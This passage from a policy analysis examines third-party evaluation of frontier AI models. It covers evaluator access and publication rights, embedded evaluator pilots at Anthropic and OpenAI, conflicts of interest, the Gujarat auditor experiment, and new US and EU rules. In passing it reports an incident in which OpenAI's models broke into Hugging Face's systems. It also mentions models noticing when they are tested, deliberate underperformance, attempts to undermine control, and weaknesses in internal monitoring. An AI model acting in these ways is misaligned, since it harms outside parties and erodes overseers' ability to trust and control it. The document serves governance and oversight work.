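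| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | More than five weeks | Evaluator, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base version, no cap on queries | Not given | Evaluator, without approval once the model is out |

The companies themselves supplied many of these answers in a survey. xAI reported the longest access, but neither it nor Google DeepMind named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask those evaluators how they used their access.

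### What evaluators get to test

An evaluator needs to test a model without safeguards to learn what the model can do, and with safeguards to learn what obstacles an attacker would face. OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version for METR's June 2026 evaluation.

Access to earlier versions of a model matters too, because training can change how it behaves in tests. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20% during training. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether its good behavior appeared at the same time as this increase.

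Outside tests can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. xAI said that its outside tests of Grok 4 ended before broad internal use.

Whether two or three weeks is enough depends partly on how many runs the developer allows at once. METR's time-horizon test, for example, needs at least 600 runs. If a run takes three hours on average, the test will take 37 days with two runs at a time and less than four days with twenty. Google DeepMind gave its evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers have, but capped their use.

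Some questions also need evidence beyond the model's answers. OpenAI let METR read Sol's raw reasoning, which can help an evaluator tell whether a model couldn't do a task or deliberately failed it. OpenAI also gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. An evaluator without access to internal records and staff has to take many of those answers on trust.

Even investigators working in OpenAI's offices have had limited access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days there investigating the breach. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI first supplied. There was so much material that they gave much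 of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Agreements can also protect evaluators' tests from developers. A developer that keeps an evaluator's questions can train the model to answer them safely without fixing the underlying weakness. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they normally don't store evaluators' prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI offered the same on request, where technically feasible.

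The EU's code of practice sets a higher standard for developers that sign it. They must give qualified outside evaluators information such as past test results, along with adequate time and access. That access can include the model's reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the code doesn't define "adequate". A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if its model has already proved comparably safe.

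### Who decides what the public reads

METR's summary of the Sol evaluation opens with a notice that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. A developer has good reasons to check a report for sensitive details, but requiring approval from communications staff is harder to justify, because their job includes protecting the company's reputation.

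OpenAI's 2025 terms also required evaluators to get permission to publish findings that could still have influenced a model's release, but let them publish their own tests of the released model without asking. OpenAI had the final say over which excerpts from the evaluators' reports appeared in its model reports.

A review can be fairly harmless in practice. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. That is reassuring, but a skeptical reader would want the missing extracts to check how METR had interpreted the model's reasoning.

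Evaluators may hold back without anyone asking them to. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgment. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong objection, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to inform them, not to get their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

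METR also offered the companies a "silent exit", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity. This option may persuade a nervous company to take part, but it can bias the published record even if every report is accurate. Suppose evaluators review 20 companies and find serious problems at 5. If 3 of those 5 withdraw silently, the public will see 17 reports, 2 of which describe serious problems. The apparent rate is 12%, less than half the true rate of 25%.

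Outsiders would have trouble noticing unpublished reviews, because evaluators often keep even the existence of their work secret. METR (2026) explains that, to protect confidential information, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and they refer to the model by a codename. This secrecy protects a company's release plans, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the evaluations that never led to a report.

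Developers do have grounds for caution. METR disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* (2026) that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The theft could have been much more serious if the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

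### The promises of September 2026

Embedded assessments partly address this security problem, since evaluators can work on company computers and the data need not leave the building.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to promise outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the commitment on September 12. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly pledged "employee level" access the same day, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

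The companies then had to settle what evaluators could publish. Constantin reported that on September 22, OpenAI released principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less for a finding that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves if they knew. If the delay has no deadline, the company can in effect block publication.

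Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's publications. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

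The right to comment on redactions lets an evaluator give readers some warning about evidence they can't see. If the evaluator thinks Anthropic has hidden a damaging finding, it can say that the redaction was unjustified, which would embarrass the company even if the finding stayed secret. Readers then have to trust only METR's judgment about the redactions, rather than both METR's and Anthropic's.

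OpenAI's first agreements, in November, were more restrictive. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It also gets the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to employee-level access. It will publish what further access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

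Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six evaluators working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine efforts to align or control them during training, testing or use inside the company. They will also check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

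Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for choosing credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR also described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, and Transluce's description of it supports both. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the accord between the White House and leading developers. It could still keep Altman's pledge later, since it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

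The most damaging restriction is probably the ban on publishing Transluce's results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, because the public has no other way to examine those models. The board's safety committee can press OpenAI to act on the results, but customers, other developers and Hugging Face itself will not see them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to explain how a company really works, including things nobody has written down. A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its employees could do so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The article mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

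OpenAI gave its account a week later, in a statement that cited a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about what the researchers had done.

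The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak reported being told that the firing was over the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job and OpenAI had given no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

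Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a rule about sensitive information while discussing safety with an evaluator, and the company can object to the breach without objecting to the discussion. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches in the same way. OpenAI has not made that information public, so we can't conclude from this episode that the company retaliated against them.

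It could still discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Nobody has measured this effect, but an employee who doesn't know what is allowed has an obvious reason to say less. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) says that METR reported several new vulnerabilities in that system later in October, so unfavorable findings were still reaching the public.

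Clear written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would reduce the problem. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. OpenAI's November announcement includes a protocol on employee discussions. Such rules would help most if they also protected employees who share too much in good faith.

### Terms that would make outside tests more reliable

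Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to grant any further request unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. This reverses the Transluce arrangement, in which OpenAI decides on each request. The proposal also gives both sides a practical standard, since they can ask whether a senior researcher at the company could see a particular record.

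They also recommend settling the terms before work begins. Once an evaluator finds something worrying, the company knows what it could lose by handing over more logs. If the contract already covers those logs, the evaluator doesn't have to bargain for them. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and state whether any redactions affected its conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company's own oversight failed.

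Under these terms, developers would risk evaluators overhearing plans unrelated to their work or later joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods like the one for some senior American bank examiners, who must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than an employee who can move there immediately.

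Legal exposure is harder to manage. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand an evaluator's notes. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer that admits evaluators takes on a risk that more secretive competitors avoid. That is a good argument for requiring every large developer to give the same access.

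An outside evaluation does the public little good unless the evaluator has both enough access to learn something and the right to publish the findings. Evaluators also need the right to report that the evidence was insufficient, as in the plan by Kalkar and colleagues for independent verification organizations.

Suppose an evaluator asks for internal logs that would reveal any serious problem, and the developer refuses. If the evaluator can only pass or fail the company, it will probably have to pass it, because it has found nothing wrong. Every developer with something to hide then has a reason to refuse. If the evaluator can instead report insufficient evidence, developers with clean logs have a reason to share them, and readers can become more suspicious of developers that refuse. Grossman described the same unraveling among sellers of goods. The incentive to share exists only if customers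 or regulators treat a verdict of insufficient evidence as worse than a pass.

Evaluators who work without an invitation need legal protection more than a better contract, because a developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue if they try to defeat its safeguards. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The rules might require them to avoid harming real users and to report dangerous flaws privately first.

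OpenAI asks people who report security flaws not to publicize the details while it works on a fix. That is reasonable when publication would help attackers, but a safe harbor should set a date after which the tester can publish anyway. It should also be hard for criminals to abuse, so that a developer could still act against someone who broke into a hospital's network and then claimed to be a researcher. A safe harbor can't give anyone access to internal models or records, so it can supplement embedded evaluation but not replace it.

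### Closeness and independence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a common objection to the September promises. An evaluator can have a desk, a company laptop and every password and still learn very little. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a company's internal transcripts shows a model doing something seriously wrong. An evaluator who reads 200 at random has an 82% chance of finding none of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the evaluator would need to read about 3,000. If the company chose the 200, the chance of finding none would be higher than 82%.

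Evaluators need enough people, tools and expertise to use their access, and methods that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about Anthropic's agreement with METR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people can investigate a few important questions well, but they cannot watch everything a company of Anthropic's size does with its models.

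Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is also too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't end its examiner's mandate.

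Social ties alone don't prove bias, and METR has published criticism of the companies it works with. METR's own admission that it left out some unflattering claims partly to preserve relationships is stronger evidence for Gyges's concern. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports only partly addresses it, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften a report that nobody can block. (Who pays the evaluator matters for the same reason, and the next section takes that up.)

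Keeping evaluators at a distance would protect their independence, but they would lose the access needed to investigate something like the Hugging Face incident. It would be better to have both embedded evaluators and teams without ties to the developer. The outside teams could rerun an embedded team's tests on released models, publish without permission and show whether the embedded team had been too generous. They could not test models that never leave the company, so it is especially important that embedded evaluators can publish what they find about those models.

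## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

An honest outside evaluator with full access to a model and complete freedom to publish can still tend to reach conclusions that suit the developer that chose it. Evaluators differ in how hard they push a model, whether they count successes that came from cheating, and how much danger they think a failed attempt rules out. A developer that knows these differences can guess what each evaluator will conclude and invite the one whose conclusions it expects to like.

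### Funding researchers who already agree

Holman and Bruner (2017) modeled this kind of selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. The scientists in their model compare two treatments, share their results and revise their beliefs, much like those in the tobacco simulations by Weatherall and colleagues. But their methods vary from one scientist to another, and some methods tend to favor one treatment. A company funds scientists whose methods favor its product, and those scientists use the money to run more experiments and so publish more than their colleagues. When scientists retire, their replacements tend to use the methods of those who published most, because universities reward productivity. The whole community can come to favor the worse treatment this way, even though no scientist takes a bribe or changes methods.

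In an invented example, ten laboratories study a drug that steadies the heartbeat but kills some patients. Five count deaths and five record heart rhythm. If each publishes one study a year, the rhythm studies favor the drug and make up half the total. The drug's maker then pays each rhythm laboratory to run three more studies a year, which raises the favorable share to 20 of 25, or 80%. If the next generation of ten laboratories divides in the same proportion as these studies, eight will record heart rhythm. With the same grants, they will publish 32 of the 34 studies, or 94%.

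Holman and Bruner had a real case in mind. Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. Drug companies supported researchers who measured how well the drugs did this. In a large government-funded trial that later counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

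Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. A public funder that rewards scientists for their publications will favor the ones whom the company has already made productive.

AI evaluators can reasonably disagree about methods, and a developer can exploit this by choosing an evaluator whose methods favor its model. Under METR's usual rule for handling cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11 hours, but another evaluator could have defended a rule that gave 71 hours. Evaluators also gain experience, contacts and a reputation each time a developer invites them, so a regulator that later looked for experienced evaluators would find mostly those that developers had invited. Nobody has measured whether developers choose lenient evaluators, and OpenAI's choice of METR, which had published criticism of AI companies, is evidence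 against this. But Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, many of whom think about AI risks in similar ways.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on what happens when clients stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed this arrangement for some plants and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

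The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, generally higher than the market price.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings soon after the original visit.
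- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended partly on how closely its readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, which favored the plants.

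Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they also reported more truthfully at the plants with the new terms, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old arrangement, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. The regulator tended to save severe penalties for extreme violations, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report.

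Repeat checks can deter false reports even when they cover only a fifth of the readings. An auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80% chance of avoiding a check, but falsifying ten cuts that chance to 11% (0.8¹⁰).

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the checks, since an auditor with no client to please could still have saved money by inventing readings. The higher fee may also have mattered, because the market price was often too low to pay for a proper audit. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, but its effect is hard to isolate because auditors and plants were also learning how the new arrangement worked during that time. A government that adopted only the central pool could not assume it would get the 80% reduction.

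### What carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. But several of the conditions that made the experiment succeed are missing in AI.

Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, so a repeat reading could show that an auditor was wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to construct. Two competent evaluators can disagree about a model's hacking ability because one used a better harness. A regulator that paid bonuses for agreement with a second evaluator might encourage both to use the same weak method.

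AI evaluations are easier to repeat than pollution audits because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. The second team could rerun the original test to look for errors or false reporting, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. Unlike those readings, a further test with a stronger harness could show whether the first team had missed some of the model's capabilities.

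Spot checks are also less effective when there are few evaluations. A pollution auditor takes many readings a year, so checking a fifth of them soon reveals a pattern. An AI evaluator might publish five reports a year, and a regulator that repeated one of them would miss a single misleading report 80% of the time. With so few reports, repeating the most important test in each would be sensible.

The auditors in Gujarat often wrote down false numbers, whereas the usual concern about AI evaluators is that they will choose an easy test or soften a conclusion. Repeating the measurements would not necessarily catch either problem. The experiment also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters, and accurate reports about AI models will have less effect if nobody has to act on them.

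### How evaluators are paid now

METR's policy of taking no payment from developers avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Because it relies on donations, it has no fee to lose if it annoys a developer, but it can lose the free usage and access that make its work possible. Donors can also have interests of their own, and donations may not cover audits of every model if audits become compulsory. A developer can also decline to work with a nonprofit that it expects to be critical.

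Anthropic has also tried a more commercial arrangement, a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI systems, including Anthropic's. A bad result from the practice could therefore hurt both partners' sales if the model was Anthropic's and help them if it was a rival's. A commercial firm can hire and train evaluators faster than a charity can, which is an advantage while there are so few, but customers would need to know who owns the practice and what else its staff sell.

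Paid evaluators have a reason to be lenient when their clients can hire someone else. Kalkar and colleagues compare them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities collapsed along with the housing market.

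A developer can benefit from shopping around even if no evaluator lowers its standards. If five honest evaluators each have a 40% chance of passing a particular risky model, a developer that must accept the first verdict has a 40% chance of getting a pass. Letting the developer try all five until one passes the model raises that chance to 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), assuming their judgments are independent. Evaluators who share methods would agree more often, which would reduce the benefit. Requiring the developer to disclose every evaluator it had approached would reduce it much more.

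### A pool that developers fund but don't control

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay fees in advance into a common pool. The fees would depend on how much evaluation their systems needed. An administrator would choose an independent verification organization (IVO) for each evaluation and pay it from the pool. Neither developers nor IVOs would help govern the administrator, and a separate body would decide which organizations qualified as IVOs.

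The plan closely resembles the Gujarat arrangement. Part of the pool would be reserved for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies paying into the pool nor the original evaluators could veto that work or touch the reserve. The body that approves IVOs would also review a random selection of their evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators on simulated cases mixed into their normal work, so they don't know which cases are tests.

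Most parts of the plan have precedents, but few precedents cover all of it. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, which FDA employees conduct. Public companies in the United States pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors. But these companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the example supports a compulsory fee for supervision but offers little support for assigning evaluators. A closer precedent is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer, and make the firm pay.

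A voluntary pool would be easier to set up but less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust to support its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the removal of posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on Meta for more once the trust runs low.

The pool would also give one administrator great power over the field. An evaluator that a developer dislikes can now find work with another developer or a charity. With a compulsory pool, evaluators would have to please the administrator, and political pressure on that office could influence every evaluation. A few developers would supply most of the money, so they would have the means and the motive to lobby the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit these risks with public approval of the budget, yearly financial audits and some protection from political change.

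Holman and Bruner's warning about merit-based funding applies here too. If the administrator chose evaluators mainly by experience, it would favor those that developers had already selected. The proposal's grants for new entrants would help. The administrator could also judge evaluators by how often they found flaws planted in test cases, since having many satisfied clients doesn't prove skill.

Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain business from a compulsory pool. That is a reason to scrutinize their case for more evaluations, but it doesn't weaken their argument that developers shouldn't pick the evaluators.

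### Random assignment and rotation

A regulator could assign evaluators without a common pool, and each developer could pay a fixed fee to the evaluator it was given. Developers could then no longer shop around for an evaluator. Random assignment would also stop the regulator from sending friendly evaluators to a favored company.

The regulator may have very few qualified evaluators to choose from. If only four organizations can properly test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and two have ties to the developer, the regulator has two left. If it draws from a wider pool, it could assign a team that knows hacking but not biology. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each IVO only for defined kinds of work and let specialists combine under one lead organization. These measures would match evaluators to tests better, but they wouldn't increase the number of specialists.

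Rotation requires an evaluator to leave after a set period. It has a different drawback: evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, and a new team might miss a problem that the old one had learned to recognize. In financial auditing, American law addresses this by requiring the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years while allowing the audit firm to stay. For AI, a regulator could appoint each evaluator for a nonrenewable three-year term and bar the developer from dismissing it early. The evaluator would have time to learn the systems and no renewal to seek, though it might still hope for other work from the developer later.

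### Conflict-of-interest rules and AEF-1

Developers could adopt conflict-of-interest rules immediately, without a new regulator. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. Under AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should not help evaluate a developer if they or an immediate family member holds shares in it directly.

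Kalkar and colleagues would also ban an IVO from selling advice or repairs to the companies it evaluates. They borrow the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Without such a ban, an evaluator could charge $1 million for an evaluation and $10 million for fixing the problems it found. It would then have a reason to keep the client happy, and the following year it would be judging its own repairs.

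These rules cover ties that are easy to define, but they don't cover what may be the most important one, the hope of being hired again. Suppose an evaluator with no shares or consulting contracts earns $1 million a year from a developer. If publishing a critical report lowers its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%, the report costs it $400,000 in expected revenue in the next year alone. Rules about shares also don't cover friendships or shared beliefs about AI. Banning everyone with a friend at a developer might exclude most of the people who understand the technology, so disclosure is probably a better remedy for social ties.

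### Insurance in place of a hired evaluator

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a law requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would assess the risks before setting a price. A developer could still choose its insurer, but a lenient assessment would cost the insurer money. If an insurer charged $5 million for a policy with average claims of $20 million, it would lose $15 million on average, whereas a hired evaluator that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

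Insurance works best for harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the insurer to cover. The worst AI disasters might not meet any of these conditions. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to pay only $10 million. Better tests and safeguards that cost $50 million and halve the risk would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million but the insurer's by only $5 million, so the insurer has little reason to demand them.

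A larger compulsory policy would narrow this gap, if insurers could afford to offer one. American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, up to a legal limit. A similar arrangement could give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But insurers base prices on past claims, and there are very few for advanced AI.

An insurer also has less reason than an auditor to tell the public what it finds. Publishing evidence that a model was dangerous could help people sue the developer, and the insurer would have to pay their claims. Insurance could therefore make private assessments more careful without anyone else learning the results. Regulators could require insurers to share their findings, but the regulators would need much the same powers as under the other proposals.

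### What laws and agreements require

Most of the current rules leave the choice of assessor to the developer. The table includes enacted laws, voluntary agreements and one bill.

| Rule | Is assessment compulsory? | Who picks the assessor? | Who pays? | What does independence mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | No other financial interest, and no fee that depends on the result |
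| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer | The IVO must demonstrate its independence to a state agency |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No, but auditors must register by 2029 | Client | Client | Registration alone does not establish it |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No | Company, from up to five IVOs | Company | The state decides which IVOs to approve |
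| EU code of practice | Yes for developers that sign, with exceptions | Developer | Left open | The evaluator must be external and suitably qualified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Promised, but not by law | Developer | Developer | Not defined |
| FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced July 2026 | Would be, every six months for the largest developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | The Commerce Department would license IVOs |

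#### Illinois

Illinois has the only compulsory audit among the enacted American laws in the table. The law applies to "large frontier developers", which the Illinois General Assembly defined partly by their revenue in the previous year. Each must hire an auditor starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws on advanced AI but don't require independent audits.

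The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. This is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities. An auditor could accurately confirm that a developer ran every test it promised in its safety framework, even if those tests were weak.

The law's financial rule is also narrow. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it was signed, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, which was the reason for caution in the example with the $400,000 loss. The law also requires conflict-of-interest screening and publication of the report,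 so readers will at least have a chance to notice if a developer replaces its auditor after a critical report.

Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in the safety of advanced AI. The first requirement will be easier to apply to record-keeping than to judgments about danger, which still have few accepted standards.

#### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't require anyone to use one. To get the status, an organization must show the state's Government Operations Agency its expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues list the law as enacted in September 2026. The Institute for Law & AI reports that SB 813 failed, but it describes a different version, probably an earlier one, in which the attorney general would have accredited IVOs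 and certified developers would have gained protection from lawsuits.

Connecticut gives companies a stronger reason to seek certification voluntarily. A company that passes an assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, though it isn't fully protected from them. This also makes a lenient assessor more valuable to companies, since a favorable verdict might help them defeat a claim by someone their product had harmed. Connecticut can limit this danger by approving few IVOs and setting the risk standards itself.

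New York City's 2021 law on hiring software shows how much can depend on who decides whether an audit is needed. The law required audits of AI tools that help employers choose workers. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes it as apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law let employers judge for themselves whether it covered their software, so a missing report did not prove a violation.

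#### The European Union

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to outside evaluation, but they choose the evaluators and can sometimes skip it under the exceptions described in the previous section. The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer can't replace those experts. The Commission can use this power when it lacks enough information to judge compliance or wants to investigate large-scale risks, so the power suits special investigations more than yearly audits.

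#### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee will hear from both the internal team and the outside auditor, so the people responsible for a problem can't be the only ones to learn about it. But the directors still work for the company, and the accord, which President Trump called morally binding, creates no new legal requirements.

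The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by the end of January. They set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything.

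Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and stands to gain from rules that favor accredited firms. The criticism is still sound, because a company that may choose any evaluator and set the scope can satisfy the accord with a very limited review. Desai's suggestion of accreditation needs more caution, because a firm experienced in checking a company's procedures may not be able to find dangerous abilities in a model, and a costly accreditation process could keep out small specialist teams that can.

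#### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act followed a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs to audit developers twice a year. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This protection could help an evaluator publish criticism without fear of being sued by a developer. But it would also protect a careless evaluator that approved a dangerous model, removing one of the few financial reasons to be thorough.

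Both proposals have the government license the IVOs, but the Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would still select and pay them. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but it does little to stop a developer from choosing the most accommodating licensed one unless the regulator also checks evaluators' work and removes those that are too lenient.

A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Developers could no longer replace an evaluator they disliked. But the government would have to recruit people with scarce skills, whom developers can usually pay far more, and the evaluators would need protection from officials who wanted a particular company to succeed or fail.

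## What developers' own tests and outside tests can each establish

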